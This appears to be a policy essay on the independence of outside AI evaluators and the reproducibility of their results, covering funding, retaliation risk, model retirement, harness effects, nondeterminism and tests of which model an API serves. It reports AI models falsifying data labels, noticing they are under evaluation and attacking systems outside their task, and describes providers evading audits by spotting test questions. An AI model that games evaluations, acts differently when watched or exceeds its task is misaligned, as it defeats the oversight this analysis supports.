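Companies have paid their own financial auditors for more than a century, and research on whether this biases auditors has produced mixed results. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002), in *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management*, found more signs of manipulated earnings at companies that bought more consulting and other services from their auditors. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, found that auditors who earned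 fees for such services were no less willing to warn that a client might go out of business. Both studies compared companies that had chosen their own auditors, so neither could fully separate the effect of the fees from other differences between the companies.

Experiments suggest that people can be biased without being dishonest. In *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias* (2010), Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman had people play auditors for the buyer or the seller of a company. The participants' valuations favoured their own side, even in private estimates that paid more for accuracy, so they seem to have believed their biased figures. An evaluator's sincere statement that a company had no influence is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds.

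The clearest test of whether an auditor's findings depend on who pays comes from pollution audits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with factories in Gujarat, India. Factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central pool and had someone else repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. Because the changes were introduced together, the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the change in payment.

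The comparison with AI fits best where a developer chooses, pays and can replace the evaluator. It fits METR and Transluce less well because they refuse fees, but they have less legal protection than financial auditors. The law requires large companies to have their accounts audited and gives auditors a right to see the records. An American listed company that changes its auditor must also disclose certain disagreements between them. A developer that drops an evaluator usually doesn't have to explain why.

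AI evaluation results are harder to check than chimney emissions in Gujarat, which a second inspector could measure again. Two honest evaluators can disagree about whether a model cheated on a task, which leaves more room for the kind of unconscious bias Moore and colleagues found.

Personal relationships are another difference. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if it followed the rules for accountants, who generally can't audit people they have lived with or dated. The field is so small that such rules might exclude many of the people able to do the work. Requiring staff to step aside from particular assessments would be more realistic.

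### Evidence of bias and retaliation

Evaluators have published a good deal that the companies giving them access would not have liked. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on AI doing AI research, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its models were used. METR objected to the sample size, the framing and the lack of detail in the questions, and thought the answers gave little information about overall risk. Anthropic still began giving a METR team employee-like access five months later.

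METR then disagreed with Anthropic again, in the month the company planned to sell shares to the public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July had been low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic was less certain in its private report, where its central estimate was just under two and it wrote that the overall speedup might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public would not have known about this difference without an evaluator who could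 read both versions.

Apollo Research has also declined to give a developer credit for a good score. OpenAI's Astra model falsified data labels in only 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Apollo had three days for the test, and 41–51% of Astra's samples mentioned that it might be under evaluation. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. In December, while talks continued, Apollo publicly criticised its access at OpenAI, which suggests that it was not afraid of losing that access.

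These cases are limited evidence against simple capture. Outsiders cannot see the tests an evaluator decided not to propose or the sentences it softened before the first draft. No evaluator in these cases told a developer that it had to withdraw a model, and doing so would strain the relationship much more. So Gyges' complaint that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority whenever it likes still stands, even though METR has criticised the company.

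No clear case of a developer retaliating against a contracted evaluator has come to light. The nearest case involves a developer's own employees. On 1 October 2026, news outlets reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that they allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said the three had broken its rules for handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026).

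The researchers, one of whom had been METR's technical contact, stressed in their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies that colleagues were now afraid to work closely with outside experts. This doesn't directly contradict OpenAI's account, because enforcing a fair rule against sending secrets to outsiders can still frighten people who talk to evaluators as part of their job. The public accounts don't establish what the researchers shared or what they had permission to share, so it is unclear whether this was ordinary discipline or punishment for candour. OpenAI did not visibly punish METR, since it announced plans for two more METR assessments in mid-November.

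Even if OpenAI was right, the case exposes a gap in the proposed protections. The AI Evaluator Forum wants evaluators to be safe from retaliatory lawsuits and loss of funding, and to be able to talk candidly with staff. But its letter doesn't ask for equivalent protection for the employees they talk to.

### Who else could pay

The usual remedy for financial dependence is to put an intermediary between the developer and the evaluator. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier developers pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum would bring its founding members together and provide the initial money. An evaluator could then criticise one company without losing its whole income. But the Forum represents the developers, which could keep the fund small or steer it towards evaluators they are all comfortable with.

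A compulsory levy with an independent board would be safer. The American regulator that inspects financial auditors works roughly this way, since the law makes listed companies pay for it and none can stop paying after a bad inspection. The Gujarat experiment suggests the board should also assign the evaluators and have others check some of their work. Because so few groups are qualified, the board would often have only two or three to choose from.

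When governments pay evaluators, no money comes from the developer, but the evaluators are exposed to budget cuts and political pressure. The recent upheaval at the American testing centre makes that risk hard to dismiss. Philanthropic funding has let METR refuse fees, but Tech Policy Press calls such funding unpredictable and insufficient. A donor who owns shares in an AI company also brings back part of the conflict of interest. Evaluators could easily reduce that problem by publishing their large donors' stakes in AI companies.

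A third party could also supply the compute. For open-weight models, a public computing facility or shared service almost completely removes evaluators' dependence on the developer. For closed models, an independent fund could buy API credits and distribute them, so evaluators would not have to get credits from the company they are testing. The developer would still run the model, however, and could refuse evaluators access.

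No fund can buy evaluators continued access or permission to publish, so they need both guaranteed by contract or law. A developer could, for example, commit to several years of access, agree not to end it over an unfavourable finding, and let someone outside the company settle disputes over redactions. Transluce's process for such disputes ends with a committee of OpenAI's own foundation.

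## Whether anyone else can repeat the results

If a second team repeats an evaluation and gets the same result, readers can rely less on the first team's independence. The most exact check is a rerun, which *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) defines as running the same model in the same harness on the same tasks with nothing changed. The second team needs everything the first team had, including the same model version. A rerun shows how much the score varies by chance, but it also repeats any mistake in the harness or the scoring.

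A team can instead repeat the test with its own harness, though it still needs the model and the tasks. If it gets the same result, the result probably didn't depend on a quirk of the original software. If it gets a different one, the team has to work out which harness gave the misleading result.

An outsider can check a published claim without access to the model if the evaluator's records include the transcripts, the scoring rule and the calculations. With METR's transcripts of GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, an outsider could decide which attempts were cheating and recalculate the time horizon, even after OpenAI retires the model. But records can't show whether the model would behave the same way again.

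Incomplete records may leave even a simple question unanswered, such as whether a model is accessible. An early version of *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) concluded that models from DeepSeek and Zhipu were inaccessible. The researchers later re-examined the evidence and couldn't tell whether the models, the provider or their own time limit had caused the failures, so they withdrew the finding.

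### Retired models

Outsiders can't rerun a test on a closed model once its developer stops serving it. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, according to its *Model deprecations*. OpenAI normally gives at least six months for its main models and three for specialised variants, but sometimes only about two weeks for previews. Developers have already retired, or will soon retire, several models that outside evaluators tested.

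| Model | Outside test | Retirement date |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | The AI Security Institute's search for misalignment | 30 November 2026 |
| GPT-5 | METR's three-week evaluation | 11 December 2026 |
| o3 | Apollo Research's work with OpenAI on models that recognise tests | 11 December 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | The AI Security Institute's eight-day test | 22 January 2027 |

Some of these tests used checkpoints or access that the public never had, so outsiders could not have repeated them exactly even when the models were available. The dates are for the developers' own services. Amazon, for example, sets its own dates for Claude models on Bedrock.

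OpenAI is also ending self-service fine-tuning, which will make tests that rely on it harder to repeat. It stopped accepting new customers in May 2026, and existing customers won't be able to start new jobs from 6 January 2027.

Model retirement affects ordinary research too. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) found that a third of papers using closed models already depend on one that has been shut down. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) raises the same concern about medicine, where a review of more than 4,600 studies found that about two-thirds of the models they evaluated came from OpenAI. Models can become unavailable quickly. Of the 15 models originally named in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, ten were no longer available by mid-July 2026, including four that its researchers had measured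 only a month earlier.

Keeping old models online would solve only part of the problem. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025) began with 69 software engineering articles that used OpenAI's services and could partly reproduce only two. The obstacles were mostly ordinary, such as missing files, poor documentation and faulty code.

### Changes under the same name

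A model can also change while its name stays the same. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared how well the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 could identify primes among 1,000 numbers, half of which were prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

Chen and colleagues had asked GPT-4 to reason step by step. The March version did, in answers averaging 638 characters. The June version didn't. Its answers averaged four characters and called almost every number composite, so about half were right. This doesn't prove that GPT-4 had become worse at arithmetic, but anyone who repeated a March test in June without specifying the version could have got a very different score.

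Evaluators can avoid this kind of change by requesting a dated version, but that doesn't protect them from faults in the service. In August and September 2025, three bugs degraded some of Claude's answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* reports that one bug sent requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers with the wrong configuration. It affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, but never more than 0.18% of requests on Amazon Bedrock. Anthropic's own evaluations missed the problem, so an outside group testing the model at the time would have had little chance of noticing it.

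A developer can also update a model's safeguards without changing its weights. When Claude Fable 5 came out in June, for example, it sent sensitive requests to Opus 4.8. By August, Anthropic was sending flagged biology requests to Opus 5 instead and had updated the classifier that flags them. A team that repeated a June biology test in September would therefore have measured a different mixture of models, even though the model's name in both reports would be "Claude Fable 5".

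Results can also depend on whether a team uses an app or the API. In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request normally goes to an Opus model automatically, with a notice to the user. API customers have to set this up themselves, and until they do, Fable stops, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. One team could therefore record an answer from Opus where another records a refusal. OpenAI may similarly send flagged cybersecurity requests to GPT-5.2, according to its *Cyber Safety*.

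A careful evaluator can at least see these switches. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that, at launch, the model also had a safeguard that secretly weakened its answers about frontier AI development. Anthropic estimated that it affected about 0.03% of traffic. After researchers objected, the company apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible. If it had stayed hidden, evaluators testing whether Fable 5 could speed up AI research might have underestimated the model, and rerunning the tests would have repeated the error.

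### Different harnesses and token budgets

Two teams can test the same version of a model and get quite different scores. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of software tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Anthropic's own Claude Code. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) points out that researchers often present gains of two to four points between models as meaningful progress.

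A larger token budget doesn't always explain the gap. *What Does a Harness Buy?* cites a model that scored 57.8% in one harness and 52.1% in another, although the lower-scoring harness used 65 times as many input tokens. How a team connects the harness to the benchmark can matter even more. One harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a full one.

A second team can't correct for these effects with a standard adjustment, because a harness that helps one model may hurt another. It also can't assume that a harness with the same name is the same software, since popular harnesses get more than two updates a day.

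Safety results depend on the harness too. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks systems outside its task. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) reports that, in preliminary experiments, the attack rate could fall more than 100-fold when OpenAI replaced its research setup with the harness and instructions of a real product. A team that repeated the test in the product's harness might see almost no attacks and wrongly conclude that the original finding was wrong.

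### Different answers to the same request

Even an exact rerun at temperature zero, where the model should always choose its most probable next token, may not give the same answer. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that researchers sent an open-weight Qwen model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at this setting and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

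This happens because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total. In an extreme case, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives zero, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

A server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the server adds numbers. This normally changes the results only slightly. But if two tokens are almost equally probable, it can change which one the model chooses, and the rest of the answer may then differ. Evaluators using an API can't control this, because the batch size depends on how many other people are using the server.

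*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) found that caching can have a similar effect even when a server handles one request at a time. It also cites a study in which changing only the software that ran a model moved benchmark scores by up to 16.6 points. On Anthropic's newer models, evaluators can't request temperature zero because the API rejects the setting.

Before looking for any of these causes, a team should check whether chance alone could explain a disagreement. Suppose two groups test the same model on 100 tasks each and report 62% and 55%. By the usual formula for a pass rate, the standard errors are about 4.9 and 5.0 points. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares:

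√(4.9² + 5.0²) ≈ 7 points

The gap is also 7 points, and if there were no true difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large nearly a third of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the true difference runs from about −7 to 21 points, so the results don't contradict each other. They also don't show that the two setups are equivalent, since a true difference of 15 points would fit the same data. Each group would need about 400 tasks to halve the error. If both groups had used the same 100 tasks, they could compare the results task by task, which usually gives a smaller error.

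Chance is less likely to explain an older disagreement over Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic reported a score of 65% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, but Epoch AI ran the test 16 times and got an average of 55%, give or take 3 points. Epoch AI attributed the gap to different settings but couldn't identify which ones mattered, because people who run benchmarks often don't report their prompt or temperature.

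### Testing which model an API serves

Evaluators can also test whether a service is running the model it advertises. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a method for open-weight models, which many companies host. It compares a service's answers with those of the published weights:

1. Choose a set of prompts, such as 25 unfinished passages from Wikipedia.
2. Collect about ten answers to each prompt from the published weights and ten from the service, using the same settings.
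3. Compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, character by character. If both sets come from the same model, an answer from one set should resemble an answer from the other about as much as it resembles the rest of its own set.
4. Find out how large a difference chance could produce. One way is to mix all the answers, divide them at random into two new sets and measure the difference again, many times. If the real difference is larger than almost all of the random ones, the service is probably not running the model as published.

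In simulations, Gao and colleagues' method had a median detection rate of 77.4% for models they had compressed or watermarked. They then tested 31 versions of four Llama models that nine companies hosted in summer 2024, and 11 failed. No test cost more than a dollar. Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded one of the nine companies, Together AI, whose models all passed. The researchers disclose this connection and say they did not share the work with any of the companies before publication.

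A company can fail the test without cheating, for example by compressing the weights to save memory or setting up the software incorrectly. For an evaluator, the reason matters less than the size of the change, and some of the services differed from the published weights about as much as a different model would.

Closed models are harder to check because outsiders don't have the weights for comparison. An evaluator can save answers from the first day of a test and compare them with later ones. This can reveal a change, but it can't show whether the service was running the right model on the first day.

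Researchers who buy access through unofficial resellers face the greatest risk. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 such services in 187 academic papers. People use them because official access is expensive or unavailable in their country. Of 92 projects that called language models through an API, all from two 2024 conferences, 21 used at least one of these resellers.

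Zhang and colleagues examined 24 models sold by three of the resellers. They used a fingerprint test, which compares a model's answers to carefully chosen questions with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 failed, and three more differed substantially from the official version. On a medical exam, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's API and about 37% through the resellers. On safety tests, some harmfulness scores were nearly twice the official model's, while others were lower. A published jailbreak might therefore have worked on a different model from the one named in the paper's title. The failure rate may not apply to the 14 resellers that weren't tested.

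A determined provider could evade these checks. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how a provider could use a compressed copy of the model, randomly mix in answers from a cheaper one, or recognise test questions and send only those to the real model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) reports that fingerprints often miss compressed copies and proposes a different statistical test to detect them.

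Some APIs also return token probabilities, and a shift in these can reveal a change to the model. But *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) shows that GPT-4.1's probabilities varied between identical requests containing only the letter "x". An evaluator has to measure this normal variation before treating a shift as evidence that the model has changed. Testing at the beginning and end of an evaluation is still worthwhile, because most unannounced changes are probably accidents or routine updates that nobody is trying to hide.

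### What would make results easier to repeat

| Remedy | Main cost | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting the harness and its settings | Some staff time | The evaluator, and the developer if the harness is confidential |
| Publishing transcripts | Removing dangerous material, and replacing test questions that become public | The evaluator, and the developer if the outputs are confidential |
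| Keeping fixed versions for researchers | Chips and staff to run each old model | The developer |
| Archiving weights with a third party | Strong security, and enough chips to run the models | The developer and the host |
| Repeating the work on open-weight models | Chips and engineering time | Usually nobody else, if the licence allows research |

Evaluators should start by reporting their settings, because this takes little effort and every other remedy depends on it. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) recommends stating the model version, harness, tools, limits on time and retries, computing environment and, where available, token use. For closed models, evaluators should add the dates, the company that served the model and how many requests went to another model.

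Published transcripts would let outsiders check much more. Epoch AI already publishes the prompt, answer and score for each question in its own benchmark runs. Publishing transcripts is harder when the tests cover dangerous abilities, for the same reasons governments keep their test tasks secret. Evaluators could instead show the full transcripts to a second evaluator under a confidentiality agreement. For unreleased models, OpenAI's contract terms would probably require evaluators to get its permission even to do this.

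Fixed versions would make proper reruns possible, but Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) explains that the cost of keeping models available grows roughly in line with the number served. Developers could reduce this cost by running old models for only a few scheduled weeks a year. Anthropic has made an exception for Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026 but still offers through the API on request, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. It has not promised to do the same for other models. OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity for a retired model, but a university probably couldn't afford it.

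Anthropic has also promised to keep the weights of its public models, and of new models it uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. This makes it possible to rerun evaluations later, but it doesn't give anyone the right to do so. The promise also may not cover the early checkpoints that evaluators often receive. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Mowshowitz suggests arranging for someone else to take over the weights if Anthropic closes.

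An independent archive would remove the dependence on one company. Storing even a very large model takes only a few terabytes, but protecting the weights from theft and running them would cost far more than storage. The archive would also need the developer's serving software, standing instructions and filters, because the weights alone would not reproduce the product that evaluators tested. Developers have little reason to hand these over voluntarily, so the law would probably have to require it, perhaps with a delay of a year or two to protect trade secrets.

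Open-weight models allow the most exact repetition. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, and all 1,000 answers about Feynman came out identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the improved version took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that two training runs of a small model also matched exactly. Teams still need the same hardware and software versions. A university could do this on public compute or shared hosting without owning the chips, but that would only test whether a method works and couldn't confirm a score for Claude or GPT.

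These remedies don't help the public much with models that developers use only internally. Only people the developer admits can rerun METR's work inside Anthropic or Transluce's tests of OpenAI's internal-only model, and the developer can replace the model before a second team arrives. Developers could admit a second evaluator just to review the first one's transcripts and calculations. This would take much less time than a new assessment, and the reviewer could tell the public whether the conclusions follow from evidence that neither evaluator is allowed to publish.
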